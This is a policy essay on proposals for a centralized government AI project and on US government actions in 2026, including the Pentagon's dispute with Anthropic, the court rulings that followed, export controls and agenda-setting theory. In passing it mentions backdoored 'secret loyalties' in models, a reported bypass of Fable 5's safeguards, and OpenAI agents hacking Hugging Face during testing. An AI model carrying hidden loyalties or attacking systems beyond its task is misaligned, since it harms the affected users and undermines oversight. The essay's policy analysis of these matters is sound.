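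These rules would frustrate anyone who had joined the project to win a race. An engineer who stopped a run for no good reason could delay the project by hours, and a spy could cause such delays on purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that risk because there might be no time to ask for permission in a real emergency.

### What would happen to other developers

Under Belfield's proposal, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a while. The partnership would sell or pass on its old chips when it moved to a newer generation. Private frontier research would remain legal. Companies outside the partnership could train smaller models or build products on the partnership's models, but they couldn't compete for the lead.

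Licensed companies in the member countries might receive copies of the partnership's weights so that they could adapt the model and sell access to it. Belfield compares this with an enrichment plant that sends nuclear fuel to power stations. The comparison fails for theft, because an inspector can detect stolen fuel by checking the remaining stock against the records, but copying the weights leaves the original in place.

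He concedes that going from perhaps four frontier projects to one would concentrate power and might leave untried some approaches that a competitor would have pursued. With a single project, a bad choice may go unnoticed until a foreign developer pulls ahead.

### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

The Manhattan Project supports the claim that a government can gather scientists, money and materials in secret and achieve something extraordinary. But in 1941 there was no atomic bomb industry to take over, with customers to serve or investors expecting a profit. A government AI project would have to take over companies worth trillions of dollars or deprive them of resources. Aschenbrenner concedes that his version would give companies an unprecedented role, since private companies today make parts for nuclear weapons but may not hold a complete one.

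The Manhattan Project also had a clear endpoint, because the Trinity test showed that the bomb's design worked. A frontier AI project has no such endpoint, because each model can help to build a better one, so its emergency powers have no natural end. The law on nuclear secrets protects a narrow body of knowledge and materials that inspectors can measure, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an inspector in a data center would find no physical trace that distinguished a forbidden computation from a permitted one.

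### Does centralization buy time for safety?

Suppose two American developers are a month apart, and the best Chinese developer is seven months behind the leader. If the leader pauses alone, its American rival catches up after a month, but if the two merge, the combined project can pause for seven months before the Chinese developer catches up. Aschenbrenner has something like this in mind when he writes of using some of the lead for safety.

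But a law that made both developers pause would also give them seven months, without moving anyone to a new site. If the merger set progress back three months, only four would be left, and fewer if it prompted China to speed up. Merging would pool computing power, which could lengthen the lead, but Hadshar and Davidson expect bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas to shorten it, and they don't know which effect would be larger. They add that competition can sometimes improve safety, since developers have a reason to look for faults in each other's models.

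Even with a longer lead, the people in charge would have to be willing to use it to pause. A president who had persuaded Congress to spend trillions on beating China would find it awkward to announce one. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Several of its scientists later decided that exaggerated fears of German progress had made the work less cautious than it should have been. They had accepted a small risk that the first test would set fire to the atmosphere. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested the bomb in July.

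Private developers can sometimes slow down without a government project. Amodei confirmed in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, Ya Libnan reported. He also asked for the government to have the power to block training or releases, because only a law would make everyone comply. This supports compulsory pauses much more than a merger. Aschenbrenner would answer that a regulator couldn't react quickly enough, but an official with legal authority to stop a training run could, if informed in time, act as fast as one who managed it.

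Centralization could provide extra time, but only if the project's leaders were willing to use it. A binding rule for all developers could probably achieve most of the same benefit. The argument for a merger is much stronger if companies can evade such a rule.

### Could a state keep the staff and the know-how?

If soldiers took over a developer, they would have its chips, weights and code, but they might still be unable to build the next model. Much of that ability depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and never write down. jhallard describes training runs that succeed or fail for reasons nobody understands, and decisions that experienced people make partly by instinct. Meta hired top researchers from its competitors for tens of millions of dollars each and still didn't catch up, which suggests that how a team works together matters as well as its talent.

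The essay describes a scenario in which the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals to help with military work. At first nobody resigns, but people stop working late, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four senior researchers leave. Reorganizing their teams uses up everyone's attention, investors start to worry, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work, which requires clearances and splits the staff. By the end, the company has fallen behind and is under state control.

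jhallard acknowledges that this scenario is a thought experiment with invented details. Each step makes the next one worse, but a government that noticed the trouble early could raise pay or back down. The scenario also begins with one unwilling company whose staff can easily move to a competitor. If the government had absorbed every frontier developer, people who resigned would have to go abroad or give up frontier work. Many would find it easy to give up, because a surprising number of core researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars.

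Staff might support a government-led project they believed in. The Manhattan Project recruited scientists who feared a Nazi bomb and whom no private developer was trying to hire. According to Ya Libnan, in late 2026 many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones. These employees might welcome a government project that slowed the work down and leave one that sped it up.

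A state that takes over frontier research to stop or slow it can succeed even if many of the researchers leave, but a state that wants to keep the lead needs them to work hard, and no law can make them do that. For this reason, Belfield's voluntary partnership is more promising than a seizure.

The staff may lose this power, because developers are trying to automate as much of their research as they can. Coercion can easily damage a company that relies on 200 irreplaceable people, while a company where 15 executives supervise automated research looks more like an ordinary defense contractor. jhallard thinks that a patient government might get control more easily by waiting. But in the meantime, automation would make the executives more powerful, which is what worries Ackerman and Aschenbrenner.

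### Is public control more accountable?

Aschenbrenner trusts the US government's old institutions more than AI companies' new ones. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for a long time, whereas he writes that the companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Citizens can at least vote a president out, but if superintelligence is as powerful as he expects, a chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the government.

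Elections may be too slow to hold the project accountable, though. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2030, two or three years after the project begins. A project that began soon after the November 2028 presidential election could finish before voters chose another president. Until then, accountability would depend on Congress, the courts and inspectors, who can't check work that is kept secret from them. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid part of its funding in a trust account that even the Cabinet didn't know about. Scientists who objected to using the bomb on Japan had no official channel with any power. Four physicists advised the committee that considered the question, but none was a full member and their advice wasn't binding.

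Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a single Western project would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power. It would remove the competitors who have the skill and motive to expose misconduct. With no rival to undersell it, the project could keep its best systems to itself, leaving everyone else weaker by comparison. The project and the president would also be closer, leaving fewer independent centers of power.

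A particular worry about a single project is secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person or group. In a single project, a plotter would have to deceive only one set of experts. If there were four developers, experts at the other three might test the model and discover the loyalty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become the de facto world government if AI progress then accelerated enough.

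Private development can concentrate power too. One company might pull far ahead once AI does most of the research, and then nobody could constrain it either. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could prevent this. It might require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best. They would also limit a single project, for example by letting it only train and test models while private companies adapted them and sold access. But they haven't seen a plan that would still constrain the project once it had become very powerful. A monopoly could break a promise to share its models because it wouldn't face the competition that forces other companies to sell good products to survive.

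They hold these views tentatively and say they would have to reconsider if security were possible only with a single project, or if regulation failed to restrain competing developers. They also put the chance of a disaster from AI escaping human control below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might accept much more concentration of power to reduce that risk slightly.

Some of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals would help with accountability. Employees could raise objections anonymously, through a representative, with a panel that would have to try to resolve them. A special inspector general with technical staff could demand records and report to Congress. Whistleblower law might also need to change. It protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger is hard to prove when an AI hasn't yet done anything. She suggests protecting anyone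 who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

With these protections, a public project could be more accountable than a private developer is today. Without them, a classified project would probably be less accountable, because competitors, journalists, courts and the government still constrain a private developer. The hardest case would be a president who wanted a new model that the board had refused to approve. The board would have the law on its side, but the president would control the security forces guarding the data center.

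## What the United States government did in 2026

In 2026, the United States had no government-led AI project and no safety board that a president could overrule. Its longest dispute with an AI developer began over how the military could use a product it was already buying.

### The Pentagon's terms

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute that followed. Judge Rita Lin issued it on August 27, deciding the case without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the facts that mattered.

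Before 2026 the Pentagon gave no sign of distrusting Anthropic. It granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Military users had more freedom than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations, but Anthropic's usage policy barred them from mass surveillance of Americans and from lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

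In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped all but two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. He also thought that surveillance law predated what AI could now do with Americans' data, and that Claude might collect more of it than the user intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

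The Pentagon answered that Congress and the courts limit what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. Michael later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its red lines. If he remembered this correctly, it was a poor proposal, since an officer under attack can't wait for a vendor to respond. Amodei said publicly that the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

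Both positions were ordinary in a negotiation. A buyer can insist on a tool it can use for any lawful purpose, and a seller can refuse to sell a product for a job it considers the product unfit to do. If they can't agree, there is usually no deal. Hegseth seemed to have that in mind on February 24, when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

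But he ended the meeting with an ultimatum. If Anthropic didn't accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Lin pointed out that the two threats are inconsistent, because the second implies that Anthropic is essential to national security and the first implies that it is a danger. The second threat also raised the question of whether the government could use the act to order a developer to do research, though nobody had to answer it. Removing the usage policy required only a change to a contract. But if Claude's training had made it refuse some military task, Anthropic would have had to train a new model,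 because it can't update a finished one like ordinary software.

### The designation

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would get six months to phase it out. Trump accused Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company," of trying to dictate how the military fights.

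Hegseth's post, a little over an hour later, went far beyond government purchases. He accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, announced the supply chain designation, and told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this instruction would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

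The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated March 2, Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and his letter reached Anthropic on March 4. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change how it behaved during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" under a hostile company's control. He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

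The technical part of this argument failed in the lawsuit. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it can't open, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. The government then argued more narrowly that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a future version. That is possible in principle, since nobody can fully inspect a large model. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other developer's model, so its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic in particular.

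In its other dealings with Anthropic, the government didn't appear to treat the company as a suspected saboteur. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, after Anthropic had briefed officials on its Mythos model, Amodei had what Anthropic called constructive talks at the White House about working together on the model. News outlets reported at the time that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos.

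Companies still took the designation seriously. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what it meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to weapons. Anthropic estimated that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

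### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
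| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25, by two votes to one |

Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26 that stopped the government from carrying out the two directives and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. The injunction still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

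On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude under § 4713, although a court had stopped it from doing so under the other law. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the D.C. Circuit's order "a resounding victory for military readiness," as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported.

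The appeals court heard arguments on May 19. On June 3 the Pentagon reconsidered its designation of Anthropic and kept it, so Anthropic filed a second petition in case the new decision made the first one moot (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court combined the two petitions.

In her August ruling, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic wasn't an adversary under § 3252 and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, that had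 taken only interim steps.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. Thayer agrees with Lin that invoking national security can't end judicial review, but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a contractor had to stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

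Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of § 4713 when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt that the company's motives were noble, but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

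The two rulings are fairly consistent on the statutes. The statute Lin applied refers to an adversary who subverts something, which suggests hostility, while the one the D.C. Circuit applied refers to any person who manipulates something, which can be done innocently. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her statute. The rulings are harder to reconcile on speech. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority saw no causal link between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had tolerated the advocacy for years and had kept negotiating. Lin thought the continued negotiations supported such a link, because they showed that officials were willing to make a deal quietly once they had punished the company in public.

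The timing supports Lin's view, since nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic before newspapers reported the dispute. Michael's memorandum cites the press coverage as a reason. The best evidence for the other side is that Anthropic's contract refusal also came immediately before the sanctions, so timing alone can't show whether the refusal or the publicity prompted them. Hegseth's January policy would have put the company in conflict with the Pentagon even if Amodei had never spoken to a journalist, though that conflict might not have led to a boycott.

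Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage, and that otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked. National Law Review makes the same point about ordinary software. A company that can cut off a customer for not paying can also deny the government access, and one that sends out updates can change the product.

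Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests for safety reasons, and under the majority's reading, those refusals can count as manipulation. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the court accepted his preference for a "clean break" over a slower review of each system. A developer that wants Pentagon business now has a reason to consider how officials will view a safeguard before training it into a model.

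The ruling covers Pentagon work and doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, but contractors can't always tell what counts as Pentagon work. The standard contract clause forbids them from using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract," and it is unclear whether that includes, say, accounting software with Claude built in. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely, which for them would be close to the boycott that Lin struck down.

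On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, mainly arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of retaliation, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction, and full appeals courts rarely rehear cases. The designation remained in force in the meantime.

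### The June 2 testing order

While the Pentagon was trying to remove one developer's safeguards, other officials were working on a way to test models before release. The executive order of June 2 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Participation is voluntary, and developers decide whether to release the model.

An executive order directs federal agencies. It can bind a private company only if a law gives the president that power, as the Defense Production Act did for President Biden's reporting rule. Trump's order doesn't require companies to do anything, and it expressly states that it should not be read as a licensing requirement. If testers found that a model could break into bank networks, they could warn the developer, but they couldn't cite the order as authority to stop the release.

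The government keeps the threshold for which models the order covers secret. Publishing a list of dangerous abilities would reveal to foreign governments what American officials fear most, and it might tempt developers to train models that score just below the threshold. But secrecy makes a voluntary scheme very hard for outsiders to judge. If a developer releases a strong model without any test, the public can't tell whether the model fell below the threshold or the developer declined to cooperate.

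Under the draft that allowed 90 days for government review, a developer that released a major model every three months would have had one under review all year. With a 30-day period, it would have one under review for at most a third of the year. The longer period would have given testers time to examine a model properly and perhaps to test the developer's fixes. After Sacks's phone call stopped Trump from signing an earlier version, the final order set the shorter period and kept the review voluntary.

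The people who feared delay won the argument within the administration, and for ten days the government's policy on new models relied on voluntary cooperation.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's June 12 directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. American hospitals and software companies that relied on Fable 5 also lost access.

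The government acted under export control law, which for decades has covered "deemed exports" as well as physical shipments. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a citizen of another country, the law generally treats this as an export to that country. The directive applied a similar idea to a commercial AI service. It covered people who only typed questions into a model and never received its weights.

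The same idea explains why the directive applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. A researcher from Canada or India who had used Mythos 5 on June 11 to analyze an experiment could not lawfully use it on June 13. None of the government's other acts in 2026 affected a developer's research so directly, though this seems to have been a side effect of a rule about nationality. The Commerce Department did not tell Anthropic which experiments to run or stop.

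Officials gave the public little explanation. If they were reacting to the possible way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found, a restriction on foreigners was an odd remedy. It would keep criminals abroad from using the model, but if Anthropic ever managed to restore the service for citizens alone, American criminals could still use the same method.

The Commerce Department partly relaxed the restrictions on June 26 and withdrew them on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Regulations usually last longer, but 18 days is enough time for a company to lose customers, who can switch to a competitor in an afternoon.

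Anthropic would have had a harder time challenging the Commerce Department in court than it had against the Pentagon. The department's main power over civilian exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and Congress exempted actions under that act from the usual law on reviewing agency decisions. Anthropic relied on that review law when it persuaded Lin that the Pentagon's designation was arbitrary. A company can still bring a constitutional claim against an export control, but it would need evidence of something like retaliation, and a letter about a security flaw is much weaker evidence of that than Hegseth's post was. The export power also acts faster than the supply chain laws and affects more customers.

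In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. No law or order required this, so it was formally voluntary. But the government had just forced a competitor's two best models offline, and OpenAI's executives must have wondered what would happen if they refused. The public can't tell whether they agreed because they found the government's concern convincing or because they feared getting a similar letter.

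### From the August framework to the Super Intelligence Force

The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10. The threshold in the June order was also secret, so the public did not know which models the scheme covered or what developers had agreed to do with them, though the companies presumably did.

On September 29, technology executives signed an accord at the White House committing to police themselves. *Trump names national intelligence chief* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding," which implies that no court can enforce it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) says the accord includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, which had lost in the D.C. Circuit four days earlier, was one of the signatories.

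The accord could allow closer scrutiny of a company than the June order does. An auditor who looks at internal controls might ask how a developer protects its weights or decides which staff may use an unreleased model, while a government tester sees a finished model shortly before launch. That depends on what the auditor may see and whether anyone outside the company can read the findings. A developer that ignored a bad audit would break a promise to the president and would have to guess how he might respond. He can also show his displeasure in ways outside the accord, as he did with Anthropic in February.

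Trump also signed an executive order that day directing federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition of the term. Congress or an agency could later use that definition to decide which systems a rule covers.

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* names three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei and then written the memorandum against Amodei's company. The group has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do about them.

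In an interview on September 30, Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing stronger models and said that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with the harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." The group's charter calls for addressing threats while preventing overregulation. Neither his comments nor the charter suggests that the report will recommend licenses.

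Clayton's favorite comparison is with aviation, where he said the government promoted the industry and safety at the same time, as it would for AI. But the government promotes aviation safety by forbidding airlines to carry passengers in aircraft it hasn't certified, and it investigates crashes whether or not the manufacturer agrees. If the task force took the comparison seriously, it would recommend much stronger powers than Clayton has said he wants.

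The federal government adopted no binding rule on frontier models in the months after October, and Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December. In November, officials pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, but that concerned the leadership of a chipmaker rather than rules for frontier models.

### What was voluntary and what was not

An act counts as compelled here if ignoring it would break the law. Some acts fall between compelled and voluntary because refusing is legal but expensive. "Release" means the decision to offer a model to customers, "use" means what people may do with it or who may have it, and "research" means the developer's own work on new models.

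| Date in 2026 | Act | Voluntary or compelled | What it reached | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 9 | "Any lawful use" clause in Pentagon AI contracts | A condition of selling to the Pentagon | Use | No known change |
| February 24 | Threat to use the Defense Production Act | A threat | Use, perhaps research | Hegseth chose the designation instead |
| February 27 | Ban across federal agencies and boycott by contractors | Compelled | Use | A court held both unlawful |
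| March 3 | Designation under § 3252 | Compelled | Use | A court held it unlawful |
| March 3 | Designation under § 4713 | Compelled | Use, and indirectly training | In force; rehearing request pending |
| May | Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary | Release | No known change |
| June 2 | Executive order on access before release | Voluntary | Release | In force |
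| June 12 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Compelled | Use, and research by foreign staff | Withdrawn June 30 |
| June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Voluntary in form | Release | No legal order behind it |
| August | Testing framework | Voluntary | Release | Unpublished as of September 10 |
| September 29 | Self-policing accord | Voluntary | Company controls, perhaps research | No legal force |
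| October 4 | Super Intelligence Force | No duty on developers | Nothing yet | Report due around February 1, 2027 |

In 2026, the United States government relied on voluntary requests when it dealt with the release of frontier models in general. Its compulsory acts targeted only Anthropic and dealt with who could use that company's models. It never made a general rule that every frontier developer had to obey before training or releasing a model. The compulsory acts did not bind other companies, though they may have made those companies more nervous.

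The compulsory acts also pushed in opposite directions. In February the Pentagon punished Anthropic for placing too many restrictions on what its models could do. In June the Commerce Department acted because the restrictions on Fable 5 might have been too weak. Both complaints could be reasonable, since restrictions meant to stop criminals may not suit the military. But a developer couldn't have learned from these two cases how strict to be, and no official had written a standard it could consult.

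The United States clearly departed from light-touch oversight in February 2026 and again in June, if light-touch oversight means that the government makes requests of developers but doesn't impose requirements. An administration that opposed regulation of AI was willing to cut a leading developer off from federal customers and to take that developer's best models away from everyone. Before 2026, a developer's executives could reasonably have treated both actions as remote possibilities, but now they have to plan for them.

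The United States government hardly changed the lasting rules for frontier AI in 2026. Federal law doesn't require a developer about to release a powerful model in December 2026 to test it for dangerous abilities, tell anyone the results or wait for a response. The developer can choose to give the government 30 days with the model, and probably will, partly because of what happened in June. If it then releases the model despite a worrying result, officials can't refuse permission, because none is required. To intervene, they would have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, as they did with Fable 5.

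Developers still controlled almost all of their research. The § 4713 ruling may influence how they train models to refuse requests, and the export directive interrupted the work of foreign staff for 18 days. No official limited the size of a training run, required a safety case before internal use, or obtained a legal right to inspect a model that a developer kept to itself. The federal reporting rule of 2023 had required developers to report planned training runs. In that respect, the government in 2026 was entitled to know less about frontier research than its predecessor, although it intervened far more forcefully.

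This could change quickly. The strongest sign of a lasting shift would be a law, or a rule for all developers, that required testing or let officials block a release. A second export directive, against a different company, would also be a sign, because it would suggest that the Commerce Department sees the power as a regular tool. A published testing framework would be a smaller step, but it would let outsiders check whether developers were following it.

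## What political conditions lead governments to act

In June 2026, American officials forced two of Anthropic's models offline within days of hearing about a possible flaw. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, but by early December the government still had not imposed a binding safety rule on developers. Two theories from political science help to explain why the government responded more strongly to the possible flaw than to the attack.

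### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon published the first theory in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He wanted to know why officials take up some problems and ignore others. Signé (2026) reviews the theory and its successors in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a report for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Kingdon sees three streams of activity that run mostly independently:

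- Problems. People in government come to see a situation as something they should fix, perhaps because of bad statistics, complaints about an existing program or a disaster.
- Proposals. Analysts and officials work out solutions. The ones most likely to survive are technically sound and easy to carry out.
- Politics. Elections, party control, interest groups and the public mood affect what leaders are willing to do.

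Policy can change when problems, proposals and politics come together, during a short period that Kingdon calls a policy window. Someone usually has to connect the three. This "policy entrepreneur" might be a lobbyist, legislator or academic who has a proposal ready and presents it as the answer to a problem people have just started to worry about.

Kingdon mainly explained how an issue gets attention, and many issues that get attention never lead to a law. Later researchers therefore divided his "policy window" in two, as Signé recounts. In the agenda window, supporters connect a proposal to a problem. In the decision window, they need enough votes and have to get past anyone with a veto. By the fall of 2026, AI safety had clearly reached the agenda window in Washington but had not made it through the decision window.

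### Birkland's focusing events

Sudden events can create an opportunity to change policy. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and asks why some changed policy and others didn't.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, sets out his definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals possible harm, to a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get.

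The Exxon Valdez oil spill clearly fits the theory, because it led Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after years of deadlock over oil pollution. School shootings are a counterexample, since they get enormous attention but rarely change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on bitterly contested issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. Birkland (1998) had already found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a focusing event.

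The Hugging Face attack fits most of the definition, because it was sudden and revealed that AI agents could do serious harm. But the direct victims were a software company that most voters had probably never heard of and that company's users. The attack also caused no damage as visible to the public as oil washing up on a beach.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April fits less well, because it revealed a hacking capability, but no disaster had occurred. It was closer to what Kingdon calls an indicator, a measurement that shows a problem getting worse. DeLeo and colleagues find no sharp line between indicators and disasters. When indicators accumulate fast enough, as cases did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, they can push an issue onto the agenda much as a disaster would. Developers release stronger models every few months, so an epidemic may be a better comparison for AI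 than an oil spill.

### Triggers and responses in 2026

The table counts days from the point at which the trigger became public, where there is a clear date.

| Trigger | Government response | Days between | Form of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publicly refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 26 | Order for federal agencies to stop using its products, February 27 | 1 | Binding; a court later held it unlawful |
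| Anthropic unveils Mythos Preview, April 7 | Executive order on access before release, June 2 | 56 | Voluntary for developers |
| Reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, early June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | A few | Binding; withdrawn after 18 days |
| OpenAI discloses its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, July 21 | AI Kill Switch Act, July 23 | 2 | Bill, still in committee in late November |
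| The same disclosure | Self-policing accord, September 29 | 70 | Voluntary |
| The same disclosure | Super Intelligence Force, October 4 | 75 | Task force; no duty on developers |
| Report linking Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese agent, October 29 | Rule on renting restricted chips through foreign data centers, November 16 | 18 | Binding |
| The same report | Export restrictions on Megaspeed and six other companies, November 23 | 25 | Binding |
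| Democrats win both houses of Congress, November 3 | Two stronger frontier AI bills, by December 4 | About 31 | A bill and a discussion draft |

All the binding responses came from the executive branch, which used powers it already had. Most had narrow targets, such as one developer or a few foreign companies. Where action required a new law, officials introduced bills, made promises and set up a task force.

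Politics can weaken a government's response without stopping it, as happened with the AI model Mythos. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) reports that Mythos partly inspired an earlier draft order that Trump backed away from. The order he signed on June 2 was voluntary. Officials had recognized a problem and had a proposal ready, but Trump would accept only a mild version.

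The AI Kill Switch Act illustrates Kingdon's point that proposals and problems can develop separately. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a very large AI system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The sponsors had probably started work before the disclosure, because two days is very little time to draft revenue thresholds and a schedule of fines.

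### Why the order of events doesn't prove cause

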